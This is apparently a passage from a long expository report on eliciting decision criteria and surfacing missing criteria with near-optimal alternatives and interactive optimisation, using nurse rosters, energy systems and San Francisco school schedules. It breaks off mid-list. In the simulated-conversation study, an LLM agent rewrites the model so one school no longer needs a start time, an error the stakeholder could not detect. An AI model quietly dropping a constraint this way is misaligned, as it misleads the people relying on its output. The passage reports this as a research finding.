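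The researchers' own list was also incomplete. Students in the first experiment wrote down an average of 1.8 criteria that weren't on it. Bond and colleagues added three of the popular ones, including the school's ranking, to the list for the second experiment.

### Twelve executives

Keeney had found a similar shortfall in a real company. In 1995, the disc-drive maker Seagate was combining about a dozen acquired firms into a single software company. Keeney interviewed 12 executives, for about an hour each, on what the new company should achieve. He first let them talk freely, then asked about customers, shareholders, society and their own careers. Afterwards he sent each executive a written list and invited additions.

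The combined list had 39 specific goals. On average, each executive had named 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had named more than half. Only seven of the twelve had mentioned significant profits. The other five almost certainly cared about profit too, and probably thought it too obvious to mention. Nurses may likewise fail to mention something that every roster so far has given them, and if it is missing from the model, the solver may produce a roster without it.

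The executives agreed as a group that the combined list represented what the company wanted. This is weaker evidence than individuals ticking goals on their own, because it is easy to go along with a colleague's goal in a meeting.

The case also gives an idea of how much pooling helps. Going by Bond and colleagues' table of who named what, three executives picked at random would together have named 28 of the 39 goals on average, and six would have named 35. These figures can't include goals that none of the twelve thought of.

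### Why people miss criteria, and what helps

A follow-up paper, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), looked for causes of these omissions and ways to reduce them. In it, 94 students listed their criteria for buying a poster, then saw a list of 36 and were asked why they had missed some. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, 49% said in effect that they had got stuck on a few aspects, and another 36% that they hadn't given the question enough attention.

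Bond and colleagues then looked for narrow thinking in their earlier data by sorting each master list into four categories. Students choosing a business school had thought of an average of 2.60 items in their fullest category and 0.58 in their emptiest. The researchers expected 1.84 and 1.36 if categories made no difference, but they did not account for chance. Someone who names items at random will still name more from some categories than from others, and the researchers picked out the fullest and emptiest afterwards. If a person cares about 14 items, in categories of 4, 4, 3 and 3, and names six at random, the average is 2.48 for the fullest category and 0.57 for the emptiest. The data therefore hardly support narrow thinking, and the evidence for it is mainly what the students said.

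Category headings have had mixed results in helping people list their criteria. Twenty doctoral students listed their criteria for a dissertation topic, then tried again on a page with headings such as personal objectives after graduating. They later ticked an average of 21.9 items on a master list of criteria. They had missed 12.3 of these on the first try and added 2.9 on the second, which left 9.4, or 43%, still missing. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the headings or just the second try produced the improvement.

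In the next experiment, with 158 students, some had headings from the start. They wrote longer lists than students without headings (12.7 items against 9.2), but both groups missed 7.9 items on the master list. A third group, which saw four examples first, missed 10.8. The examples were the school's reputation, its ranking, its faculty's reputation and the quality of its core marketing course. These examples may have kept students thinking about prestige and teaching.

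The largest experiment compared six ways of asking people for more criteria. 295 students began by listing an average of 6.39 criteria for an internship. One group then reviewed their lists. The other groups first read a message saying that people typically list fewer than half of their important criteria on the first attempt, and that most can add more without much effort.

| Request | Criteria added, on average | Students who added any |
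|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 | 20.0% |
| Message, then add any | 2.77 | 87.7% |
| Message, then add at least three | 3.08 | 86.5% |
| Message, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94.0% |
| Message, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 86.7% |
| Message, then add any under four headings | 3.56 | 81.4% |

The message alone increased the number of criteria students added fivefold. Headings raised the average by a further 0.79 criteria, a difference that could be due to chance. Students rated the added criteria about as important as their original ones, with averages of 7.23 and 7.28. Most students could name more criteria once they knew they hadn't finished, which favours shallow thinking as the explanation for their incomplete lists.

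Bond and colleagues don't report how much was still missing after the most effective request, which asked for nine more criteria. The dissertation experiment, where 4.5 added criteria accounted for 2.9 items on the master list, allows a rough guess. At the same rate, 4.87 added criteria would account for about 3.1 items. The internship students of 2008 had missed 7.9 of 14.8 items, so about 4.8, or a third of the total, would still be missing.

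Bond and colleagues also acknowledged in 2008 that they had no direct evidence that incomplete lists lead to worse decisions. *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?* offers some indirect support. People who were shown their objectives as prompts came up with better options for an important decision, regardless of their experience.

### A procedure for asking

Decision analysts use value-focused thinking, which Keeney set out in a 1992 book and in which people work out what they want to achieve before they compare options. The steps below apply the advice of Bond and colleagues, and the method Keeney used at Seagate, to a hospital ward.

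1. Ask each nurse separately what makes a roster good or bad, before showing any roster. A draft would draw attention to its own features, though it can be useful later because some preferences form only when people see an option.
2. Tell the nurses that most people miss at least half at the first attempt, and ask them to double the length of their lists.
3. Prompt by category, such as sleep, income, family and training. Then prompt by affected person, such as agency nurses, patients, and whoever looks after the nurses' children.
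4. Ask why each item matters. A nurse who dislikes an early shift after a late one may answer that she gets too little sleep. That can bring up other ways in which rosters cost her sleep, such as a day off that begins after a night shift.
5. Combine the lists and discuss them, with each person reading out one item in turn. The Dutch railway conferences relied heavily on discussion, but Bond and colleagues advise holding it only after people have written their own lists, because hearing others can redirect their thinking.
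6. Finally, show a master list drawn from other wards and past complaints, and ask the nurses to rate what they tick. Include an item that nobody should care about, to see how many tick it anyway.

No experiment has tested the whole sequence. The second step has the best evidence, and the experiment with four examples gives some reason to leave the master list until last.

The fourth step also helps the modeller avoid counting the same harm twice, which would happen if the model penalised both quick returns and the sleep lost because of them. Bond and colleagues therefore advise putting only ends, such as sleep, into the objective function and leaving out the means to them. They add that minor ends can be left out too, and give an example in which only five of 30 listed objectives enter the formal analysis.

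That may be safe when a committee compares a handful of options and can look at each one. It is riskier with a solver, which may produce a roster that does badly on the other 25 criteria. But planners who have written those criteria down can at least check the roster against them.

AI can supply a master list quickly. Simon and Siebert's *ChatGPT vs. Experts* compared objectives generated by GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and Grok-2 with professional analysts' lists from six published studies, according to INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality*. It found that most of the AI-generated objectives were reasonable individually, but that the sets left out important considerations and repeated others. Much stronger models have since replaced these four and may do better.

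Asking people first would still be worthwhile if it produced a better list. *Just-In-Time Objectives* (2025) reports an experiment in which people could choose one of three objectives that an AI system had inferred for their task or write their own. They chose one of the system's objectives in 97.8% of cases. The suggestions may have been excellent, or choosing may have been less work than writing.

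### Asking shift workers

Lee, Nigam and colleagues (2021), in *Participatory Algorithmic Management*, tried to turn workers' answers into input for a scheduling program. They first interviewed nine shift workers and two managers to find out which features of a schedule affect well-being. They identified six: the type of shift, total hours, working only on weekdays, working on both weekdays and weekends, working the same days each week, and working the same number of days.

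Another 25 shift workers, mostly in fast food and shops, then used a web tool to say how important each feature was to them. Next they chose between pairs of schedules, about 28 pairs each, and the tool estimated weights from their choices. In a model of this kind, a schedule's score is the sum of the weights of its features, and

probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

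If working only on weekdays has a weight of 2 and keeping the same days has a weight of 1, a worker choosing between them should choose the weekdays about 73% of the time. At the end, each worker saw both the stated and the estimated weights and picked the set that fitted better. Fifteen of the 25 picked the estimated weights.

The workers' priorities differed so much that almost every feature was the most important one for somebody. Of the 18 who worked as cashiers, six liked that task best and five liked it least. A chain that used the same weights for every employee would therefore misjudge what many of them wanted, even if its list of criteria were complete.

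The estimated weights correctly predicted only 55.6% of the schedule choices that the tool had not used to estimate them, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The same method was right 84.0% of the time when workers judged which colleague deserved a shift. Lee and colleagues suggest that preferences about schedules are too complex for this kind of model. For example, extra hours might appeal to someone only if they fall in the morning, which a simple sum of weights can't express.

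Most workers picked the estimated set, but they paid more attention to the weights than to the accuracy, so their choice doesn't show that the set would produce schedules they liked. Nobody used the weights to run a real workplace. The models also had only six features, so a worker who needed to avoid a particular colleague or catch the last bus could not express that through the weights.

Asking may still have been worthwhile for the workers. One said his manager kept scheduling him on days he had said he was unavailable. The three managers in the study recorded preferences by hand, one in a note on his phone. But a formal record can go out of date. IFOW, a British institute that studies the future of work, asks how often employers would need to repeat the questions to avoid relying on "fossilised preference models".

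### Do people find their preferences or form them?

One shop worker in Lee and colleagues' study first gave the most weight to her total hours and to working the same number of days each week. After comparing pairs of schedules, she agreed that working only on weekdays mattered most to her and that total hours came second to last. Lee and colleagues describe this as discovering a preference, but many psychologists would say she constructed it while answering.

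*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews the evidence that people construct their preferences when asked for them, much of it from gambles. In an experiment at a Las Vegas casino, players chose between two bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. But when the players had to name a selling price for each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the first bet priced the second higher. The likely explanation is that naming a price makes people concentrate on the sums of money, while choosing makes them concentrate on the chance of winning.

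The same thing happens without gambling. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% preferred the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, only 4% of their answers implied that preference. Economists tried hard to eliminate such reversals, but succeeded only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

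Simonson accepts that context often shapes preferences but thinks psychologists have overemphasised this. In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, he argues that much of the evidence arises because people find absolute values and trade-offs hard to judge, so they rely on whatever comparison is at hand. He thinks people also have more stable preferences, which show most clearly when they experience the thing itself. *Preference construction and preference stability* replies that theories of construction already allow for stable preferences, and that it is unclear what Simonson means by an inherent preference. *The Synthesis of Preference* agrees with Simonson that the emphasis on construction may have gone too far.

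If people already have preferences before they are asked, cues, time and repeated attempts should bring out more of them, and different methods should give similar answers. If people construct preferences as they answer, the method partly determines the result, so a modeller can't avoid influencing it. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare eliciting preferences to architecture rather than archaeology and propose a "building code" for doing it well. For a roster, that might mean asking about each trade-off in more than one way, showing people where their answers conflict, and letting them revise. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* reports an encouraging trial of a method based on this idea, but with only two people, both managers of oyster habitats.

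The dispute matters more for weighting criteria than for finding them. The gamblers cared about both the odds and the money however they were asked, and only the relative weight they gave each changed. A nurse might value avoiding a quick return at 40 euros in one answer and 300 in another, but roster C is the best of the four at either figure. Her answer that quick returns matter at all is probably more stable than the amount.

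Some influences on people's answers also wear off quickly. Simon et al. (2008) found that the shifts in people's preferences while making a decision had disappeared a week later, and in a second experiment within 15 minutes. It is therefore reassuring that the internship students still considered the criteria they had missed important about five days after ticking them.

If a hospital used a chatbot to interview its nurses about their priorities, the timing of the questions would matter. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any values. The others read a fixed AI-written text. Right after the conversation, those who had talked to a chatbot prioritised personal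 interests over social ones more than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. By the next task, the difference had almost disappeared. A nurse who has just talked to a chatbot might therefore overstate how much her own days off matter compared with her colleagues', and the hospital could check by asking her again the next day.

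## How do near-optimal alternatives expose missing criteria?

Even careful questioning leaves some criteria unnamed. Planners can look for these by showing people several good solutions that differ from one another and asking for their opinions. A nurse who never mentioned quick returns in an interview may object to them at once when she sees a roster with six of them next to a roster that has only one and costs about the same. Brill and his colleagues called this approach modelling to generate alternatives. It uses near-optimal solutions, whose scores are within a stated margin, called the slack, of the optimum. The approach helps only if some of these solutions do much better on the omitted criterion and planners can find them without knowing what that criterion is.

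### What a small sacrifice can buy

Solutions with nearly the same score can involve very different decisions. In an example from Van de Laar's *Dominance-Aware Generation of Near-Optimal Alternatives in Energy System Models* (2025), the cheapest plan is to invest 10 million euros in renewable energy and 10 million in fossil fuels. Investing 15 million in renewables and 6 million in fossil fuels costs only 5% more and may be much easier to defend politically.

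The content feed described earlier illustrates the possible gain. Optimising revenue and engagement alone gave a utility of 14.1. Suppose the designers accept a proxy score 2% lower. Revenue and engagement fall from 7.07 to 6.93 each, which frees enough of the resource to raise diversity and well-being from 0 to 1.41 each. Utility rises by 18%, to 16.7. If the designers accept a 10% reduction in the proxy score, utility can reach 18.9.

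The exchange is this favourable because the constraint is curved. With a straight constraint such as x + y ≤ 10, and x alone as the proxy, reducing x by 2% from its maximum of 10 adds only 0.2 to y. Real problems vary, but the sacrifice needed to make a solution more acceptable can be small. Netherlands Railways gave up savings worth about 0.8% of its personnel costs to make its schedules more acceptable to crews.

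### Hop, Skip and Jump

The best-known search method is Hop, Skip and Jump, which Brill proposed in 1979 and *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* presented to a wider audience in 1982. It works as follows:

1. Solve the model as usual and record the optimal cost, c*.
2. Choose a slack s, such as 2%, and add the constraint that cost may not exceed (1 + s) × c*.
3. List every decision variable that was above zero in any earlier solution. Replace the objective function with the sum of these variables and minimise it, keeping all the original constraints.
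4. Add the new solution's variables to the list and repeat step 3 until nothing new appears.

In step 3 the solver no longer tries to save money. It avoids earlier decisions as far as the cost limit allows.

To apply this to the four rosters, suppose they differ only in how two nurses share ten shifts. Each of the 20 combinations of nurse and shift has a variable that is 1 if the nurse works that shift and 0 if not. Compared with roster A, roster B switches one shift to the other nurse, and roster C switches six different shifts. With a slack of 2%, the limit is 10,200 euros.

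| Roster | Cost (€) | Within the limit | Assignments already in A | Assignments already in A or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10,080 | Yes | 9 | 9 |
| C | 10,150 | Yes | 4 | 10 |
| D | 11,500 | No | – | – |

After A, the method picks C, which repeats only four of A's assignments. It then picks B, the only remaining roster within the limit, and stops. A list in order of cost would have put B second, but B differs from A in only one shift, which a manager could easily overlook. Hopkins and colleagues argued for large differences between alternatives for this reason. People can apply knowledge that the model lacks only if they can see that the alternatives differ in ways relevant to that knowledge.

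If the manager compares A with C and mentions quick returns, the modeller can add them to the objective function and start again. Roster E, the inferior roster with regular weekdays, also qualifies, at exactly 10,200 euros.

### Early tests on land use and sewage

*Modeling to Generate Alternatives* illustrated the method with a land-use problem from a regional planning commission. The method produced plans that performed well on the model's several objectives but had drastically different patterns of land use, judging by eye and by simple numerical measures. This established that such alternatives existed, though different patterns need not differ on anything people care about. A 1979 test on a hypothetical land-use problem gave more relevant evidence because, according to Chang and colleagues, its plans also differed on an issue outside the model.

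Chang and colleagues illustrated their method with a regional sewage system. The cheapest design had six treatment plants and nine connecting pipes, and cost $1.917 million a year. When they allowed costs up to 10% above this minimum, the method found a design with nine plants and seven pipes for $2.076 million, and another with eleven plants and four pipes for $2.108 million. They suggested that the more scattered designs might be better for water quality or for reusing water later, neither of which the model included. Nobody had to choose between the designs, so the example doesn't show whether seeing them would have prompted anyone to raise those issues.

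### Can different decisions have the same result?

The method looks for solutions that differ in their decisions and assumes that some will also differ on the omitted criterion. That assumption can fail. Suppose roster F is roster A with the two nurses' names swapped throughout. If both nurses earn the same, F costs 10,000 euros, repeats none of A's assignments and still has six quick returns. Hop, Skip and Jump would pick F ahead of C. Together, A and F use all 20 assignments, so every roster would then score ten and the method would stop without finding C.

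The content feed has the same weakness. A feed with revenue at 8.34 and engagement at 5.52 also scores 2% below the optimum, but its diversity and well-being are still zero. Designers comparing it with the optimal feed would see a clear difference, but they wouldn't learn what both feeds lack.

Modellers can reduce the risk by varying the search. Chang and colleagues found that the alternatives produced by Hop, Skip and Jump differed mostly in how centralised the sewage system was. When they maximised randomly chosen sets of variables, the alternatives had similar numbers of plants but in different places. The random search might therefore have exposed a town's objection to a nearby plant, while Hop, Skip and Jump might have exposed a general preference for small plants. Chang and colleagues also got more alternatives from Hop, Skip and Jump by starting it from several solutions, which would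 help with roster F.

### A university campus

Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) tested the approach with stakeholders in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, a study of how Ruhr University Bochum in Germany could supply its campus with carbon-free energy in 2045. They interviewed 16 people, including managers, student and staff representatives, energy experts and a climate campaigner, and drew up 11 criteria from the interviews, such as running costs, staffing, land use and the number of truck deliveries. They then generated 691 designs with slacks of between 1% and 30%. In a second round of interviews, 11 stakeholders weighted the criteria, and the researchers ranked all the designs using each person's weights.

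The cheapest design ranked between about 50th and 200th by each stakeholder's own criteria, so each stakeholder had dozens of designs that suited them better. No design was in every stakeholder's top 10%, so knowing the criteria better didn't settle which one to build.

The ranks make the cheapest design look worse than it was. Even at 200th, it was ahead of about 70% of the set, and several of the top designs had similar overall scores. The ranking also came from a formula, so nobody turned the cheapest design down. Because the stakeholders had named their criteria before they saw any designs, the study shows how much a cost model can miss, but not whether seeing alternatives helps people identify criteria that interviews miss.

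Bergup and colleagues' comparison of two searches is a better test of whether different decisions produce different results. One search varied each of 13 technologies in turn, without considering stakeholders' criteria. The other varied groups of technologies chosen for their effect on a stakeholder criterion, such as those needing the most or the least space on campus. The first search covered nearly the same range as the second on seven of the 11 criteria, but much less of it on the other four: investment cost, staffing, technical difficulty and campus space.

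So varying the decisions was enough for most of the criteria but not all. The comparison somewhat favours the guided search, which made about 560 attempts, while the technology search made 130. The guided search could also vary how much equipment the university installed, whereas the technology search varied only how much energy each technology produced. All four criteria on which the guided search did better depended on installed equipment. A modeller who varies the wrong kind of decision can therefore miss a criterion even with hundreds of alternatives.

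### An Arctic town

In *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders*, Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025) let residents of Longyearbyen, on the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard, explore alternative designs for their future energy system. The current system is isolated and recently switched from coal to diesel. The researchers computed 56,050 designs and, over five days in March 2024, invited people in public places to choose one. The 126 participants, about 5% of the population, typically spent 5 to 20 minutes on the task.

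Participants moved five sliders that set investment in wind power, solar power, imported green fuels, heat storage and hydrogen. The sliders allowed only combinations that would meet the town's needs. As participants moved the sliders, the screen showed the effect on seven measures, including emissions, electricity price, visual impact and vulnerability to disruption. The designs could cost up to 125% more than the optimum.

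Most participants invested considerably in solar power and hydrogen, which the cheapest design hardly used. Emissions were a priority for 69% of them, vulnerability for 49% and the price of electricity for 47%. The median design cost 91% more than the optimum. But when asked how much extra cost would be acceptable, participants gave a median answer of 15%.

The 91% figure is probably a poor guide to what the residents would pay. Vågerö and colleagues point out that Norway heavily subsidises the town, so some participants may have assumed that somebody else would pay. The tool's design may also have raised the figure, because most combinations of its five sliders are expensive. If the range of designs widened in proportion to the extra cost in all five directions, half of them would cost at least 109% more than the optimum (125 × 0.5^(1/5)). Someone moving the sliders at random could easily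 have chosen a design as expensive as the typical participant's.

The participants' choices tended to reflect their priorities, though. On six of the seven measures, those who called a measure a priority got a better average result on it than those who did not. They also seem to have learned something about the trade-offs, since some commented on how hard it was to satisfy several aims at once.

The comments are also the best sign that alternatives can expose a missing criterion. Some people wanted to go back to coal, which the researchers had excluded because of Norway's climate targets. Vågerö and colleagues connect this wish with the town's mining history, which shaped its identity and helped to justify Norway's presence on Svalbard. None of the seven measures covered this history. Other participants asked for nuclear power or for ways to use less energy. All these people were reacting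 to absent options, so a tool that recorded only slider positions would have missed their reactions.

### Searching around people's favourites

People may like a design without being able to explain why. *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs* (Lombardi and Pfenninger, 2024) proposes a method that doesn't require an explanation. People pick their favourites from a first set of designs. For each favourite, the method compares the main technologies with their averages across the whole set and flags any that differ by more than 15%. It then searches for new designs that push the flagged technologies further in the same direction while varying the rest. Another search combines the features of all the favourites, except where they conflict.

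Lombardi and Pfenninger tested this on a model of Portugal's energy system with a slack of 10%. They invented five preferences, such as low imports and little use of hydrogen. For each preference, they chose one favourite at random from the 10% of designs that best met it. They then scored every design on all five preferences combined. About 1% of the original 260 designs scored within 25% of the best design found, compared with about 18% of the new set of 270.

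Fewer designs in the new set met the preference for building little new infrastructure. The method pushes technologies to extremes, which tends to mean building more. Lombardi and Pfenninger suggest that pushing less strongly might correct this.

Real people's preferences would also be harder to infer than invented ones. If a ward manager picks roster C because it has only one quick return, the method will pick up everything else that is unusual about C, perhaps including that one nurse works most of the Sundays. It can't identify which feature attracted the manager, so it may reproduce both. All five invented preferences could be calculated from the model's output, so the test provides little evidence about criteria that can't be, such as local identity.

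### How much slack?

Too little slack leaves alternatives that are hard to tell apart. Chang and colleagues' second sewage system differed from the cheapest in 16 of 24 possible plant and pipe locations with a slack of 5%, and in 23 with a slack of 10%. A slack of 20% produced a system with a plant at each of the 12 possible sites, which cost about 11% more than the optimum. If every community had insisted on its own plant, a slack of 10% would have narrowly excluded the only acceptable system.

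Published studies offer only loose guidance on how much extra cost to allow. Bergup and colleagues allowed up to 30% because earlier research suggested that this much is generally acceptable. Vågerö and colleagues cite a study which found that Britain's actual energy system had cost 9% to 24% more than the optimum. But that range measures the gap between the actual system and a model, and people may not have wanted to pay the difference.

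The sum that a percentage slack allows also depends on which costs the model counts. If the ward added 100,000 euros of fixed salaries to the cost of every roster, A would cost 110,000 euros and a slack of 2% would be worth 2,200 euros instead of 200. Roster D, at 111,500 euros, would then qualify, although the rosters had not changed. It is therefore safer to state the slack as a sum of money and to ask whoever will pay how large it should be.

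Any limit on slack can exclude what people want. If the nurses refuse to work any quick returns, only D is acceptable, and it costs 15% more than A. With a slack of 2%, they would see A, B and C and reject all three. The rejections would still be useful if the manager noticed that all three rosters had quick returns. The modeller could then drop the slack, ban quick returns and solve for the lowest cost. This would give D, and the ward could decide whether to pay the extra 15%.

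Allowing more slack won't reveal an acceptable solution if that solution involves something the model doesn't contain. Colorni and Tsoukiàs observe in *Designing alternatives in decision problems* that if all the alternatives are bad, people will choose a bad one even if they choose the best. In Longyearbyen, for example, coal was excluded. In Bochum, interviewees suggested storing heat or recovering it from a nearby wastewater plant, but the researchers had no cost data for either.

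### Too many options

More slack and more searching also produce more alternatives than people can compare. Hopkins and colleagues thought an analyst could handle only a few. Bergup and colleagues report that participants in an earlier study found its large set of alternatives difficult to interpret. In *MGA*, Brill, Flach and colleagues (1990) present experimental evidence that people make better decisions with a few different alternatives than with a set of similar ones. This supports showing people different alternatives but doesn't establish how many to show.

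One remedy is to let people narrow the set themselves, as San Francisco's officials did when they filtered a few thousand school schedules in a spreadsheet. Another is to look for what the good designs have in common. In Bochum, the top tenth of designs for every stakeholder made full use of deep geothermal heat and waste heat from the university's data centre. The stakeholders could therefore treat these two as settled and discuss the heat pumps and boilers, on which they disagreed.

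However, narrowing the set by the criteria people have already named may remove the designs that would have revealed a missing criterion. A shortlist of each stakeholder's top tenth has this weakness, as does van de Laar's proposal to treat every investment as a separate goal and discard any plan that another plan beats on all of them. Brill's objection to discarding inferior plans also applies here. A planner selecting six designs could choose four by the stated criteria and two that differ from those four as much as the cost limit allows.

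## How do missing criteria emerge in conversation about proposed solutions?

Interactive optimisation uses the faults that people notice in a solution to correct the model that produced it. The solver produces a solution, people object to it, a modeller or a program turns the objection into a change to the model, and the solver runs again. Each new proposal reflects the objections to the last one, so people can reach solutions that the original model would never have produced. When planners instead compute near-optimal alternatives beforehand, people can react only to those.

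### From an objection to a new roster

Suppose a manager shows a nurse roster A, and she objects to starting early on Tuesday after a late shift on Monday. Swapping that shift would satisfy her for now, but the model would still lack a criterion, so next month's roster could repeat the fault. The manager therefore has to find the general rule behind her objection. She may dislike all quick returns (early shifts that follow a late one), or she may only need Tuesday mornings free to take a child to school. Showing her a roster with a quick return from Wednesday to Thursday would help the manager tell which. If she objects again, the modeller can add a penalty for each quick return, and with a penalty of 100 euros the solver produces roster C.

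Many interactive methods only adjust the balance between criteria already in the model. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) reviews several of them. In STEM, from 1971, people see a compromise solution and choose which objectives may get worse. In NIMBUS, they sort the objectives into those that should improve, stay the same or be allowed to get worse. Ceyhan's own system, built at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, turns requests in ordinary language into solver settings. It deliberately doesn't let users add constraints or redefine the problem. If a dispatcher complained that couriers were getting too many steep hills, the system could not add an objective for hills to a model that lacked one.

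### Learning a criterion from examples

Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2006) looked for ways to prompt objections that might otherwise never come up. In *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, a program shows people the options that best fit their stated preferences, along with a few suggestions, which are options that would probably become among the best if the person had one more preference. On the ward, roster E would be a good suggestion. It is worse than C on cost and quick returns, but could be the best choice if the nurses also want to keep the same weekdays. Unlike Hop, Skip and Jump, which looks for different decisions, this method looks for options that an unstated preference could favour.

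Sometimes people can name a criterion but not define it. *Online Feature Elicitation in Interactive Optimization* (Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani, 2009) presents a method that treats such a criterion as an unknown combination of features in the data. The user says whether particular examples meet it, and each answer rules out some definitions. The program can make a good choice without finding the right definition by using each option's maximum regret, which is the most the option could fall short of the best one under any definition still possible.

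Suppose the nurses want a "restful" roster, and the ward would pay 400 euros for one. After a few answers, "restful" could still mean either at most two quick returns or the same weekdays every week. Roster C meets only the first definition, E meets both, and A meets neither.

| Roster | Cost (€) | Cost less value, if restful means few quick returns (€) | Cost less value, if restful means the same weekdays (€) | Maximum regret (€) |
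|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 250 |
| C | 10,150 | 9,750 | 10,150 | 350 |
| E | 10,200 | 9,800 | 9,800 | 50 |

The ward could reasonably choose E without asking anything more, since it would lose at most 50 euros whichever definition is right. Or it could first ask the nurses whether C is restful, and choose C if they say yes and E if they say no.

The method depends on what information the data include. If flat listings leave out street noise, no combination of rent, size and floor will reliably identify a quiet flat. But the method can sometimes learn a workable substitute for the missing information. If a nurse depends on the first bus, a rule about the earliest shift start the nurse can accept would be enough, even if the hospital's data don't include a bus timetable.

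### School zones in San Francisco

After voting to replace its assignment algorithm, San Francisco's school board approved a system of zones in December 2020. Families would choose among several schools in their own zone, but the board did not set the zone boundaries. *Optimization Meets Participation* describes how Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo searched for boundaries with people from the district and the city. In a talk on the same work, Lo notes that planners typically ask people for their preferences before showing them any feasible map.

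The solver assigns small areas, down to census blocks, to zones. It keeps the zones compact by minimising the number of neighbouring areas in different zones. Constraints limit how far the zones may differ in school places, family income and ethnicity.

The district held focus groups with parent leaders, the city's transit agency and others. The researchers also built a web tool that let people redraw the zones and see the effect on each zone's schools and pupils. Among other things, people asked that zones not cross parks, mountains or highways. The basic compactness formula did not account for this, since it counted any two areas with a shared border as neighbours, even if a highway ran between them. People might have made the same request without seeing a map, but the project had no comparison group to test this.

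The researchers first put several measures of balance into the objective function alongside compactness. The people they were working with couldn't tell how much each measure counted or why the solver had suggested a particular map. The researchers therefore kept only compactness in the objective and turned the balance measures into limits that people could adjust. A weighted sum can represent trade-offs more faithfully, but people can criticise a limit more easily because they can see what it requires.

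Limits also conflict. Some of the district's ideal requirements, such as exact racial balance between zones, left no feasible map. The researchers began with limits that the solver could meet and tightened them until it found no solution, then asked people which limit they would loosen. This produced 260 combinations of limits, and district staff used a dashboard to narrow more than 200 maps to about 25. The researchers later added a language model that turns written requests into constraints.

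Lo reports that the district used the approach in preliminary discussions about boundaries. The work shows that real people's objections can become constraints in a large model. The district had not chosen a final map when Yahyazadeh Jeloudar and colleagues wrote, so their work does not establish that families will accept the zones.

### Thousands of simulated conversations

Drossman and colleagues measured the value of conversation on a small version of San Francisco's school start-time problem. Ten schools could each start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, which allows 59,049 schedules. Language models played 436 stakeholders, such as parents and principals. Each stakeholder talked to eight versions of an optimisation agent, for a total of 3,488 conversations. The agent is a language model that can change an optimisation model and run a solver.

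Each stakeholder's utility function had three parts. The first depended on a particular school's start time. The second required the number of pupils starting at the same time, a rough measure of bus costs, to stay below a limit. The third required the average change in start times to stay below a limit. The researchers divided each schedule's utility by the highest utility the stakeholder could get, so the best possible score was 1. The table gives the results for the most structured agent, running on GPT-4.1.

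| Exchange | Stakeholders who got their best schedule | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting schedule) | 8.3% | 0.56 |
| One message and one reply | 16.7% | 0.70 |
| The same, with instructions to share everything at once | 26.3% | 0.75 |
| Full conversation | 65.1% | 0.93 |

Conversation did much better than a single message, even when the stakeholder tried to include everything in that message. But the stakeholders had the advantage of a tool that real people lack. It showed them whether each proposal was the best they could get and, for half of the stakeholders, which of their wishes it met.

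Some of the gain may therefore come from having more attempts. The conversations averaged 6.5 turns. If an agent made six independent proposals, each with a 16.7% chance of being the best schedule, at least one would succeed about 67% of the time, even if the agent learned nothing from the replies. Real attempts would not be independent, since some stakeholders are harder to satisfy than others, so the agent probably learned from the objections. A fairer comparison would give another agent the same number of proposals but no reasons for the rejections.

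The conversations also didn't have to reveal a new kind of criterion. The agent's model already had terms for crowding and change, and the agent could fix any school's start time, so it only had to find out which of these three criteria mattered to the stakeholder, and how much.

A general-purpose chatbot with no instructions about the problem found the best schedule in 31.4% of conversations. It often tested schedules one at a time instead of using an optimiser. Giving it a description of the problem and a starting model, and running the solver for it, raised the figure to 50.2%. Also converting the solver's output into a readable schedule raised the figure to 54.8%.

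The most structured agent, which had four tools instead of writing its own code, reached 65.1%. It could fix or forbid a school's start time, change the weight of an objective, set a limit on an objective, or remove a constraint. Restricting the agent to these tools prevented errors that stakeholders couldn't detect. In one conversation, an agent that wrote its own code offered to leave some schools without a start time. The simulated principal agreed, and the agent rewrote the model so that one school no longer needed a start time.

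However, the tools limit how the agent can act on an objection. For example, it cannot add a general rule that neighbouring elementary schools should finish at the same time, as many do in San Francisco's real schedule, so it would have to set the schools' times one by one.

With GPT-3.5, the structured agent succeeded in 34.4% of conversations and the chatbot in 11.0%. The gap was widest with GPT-4.1, at 65.1% against 31.4%, and narrowed with GPT-5 to 63.3% against 44.7%. The structured agent might have done better with GPT-5 if the researchers had redesigned its instructions and tools, which they had built for GPT-4.1. Much stronger models have since appeared, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of the gap today.

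### Preferences that a proposal triggers

*ACCORD* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find preferences that people form only during a conversation. The agents shop or book travel for simulated users in 200 scenarios, which include four kinds of preference:

- An unstated requirement is something the user needs but hasn't mentioned, such as a shoe size.
- A flexible preference is also unstated, but the user will accept something else with some loss of satisfaction.
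- An unachievable preference is for something unavailable, such as a colour that is out of stock. The agent has to explain the problem and find out the user's second choice.
- A triggered preference forms when the user learns a new fact. Someone buying running shoes may want a carbon-fibre plate only after hearing that some shoes have one.

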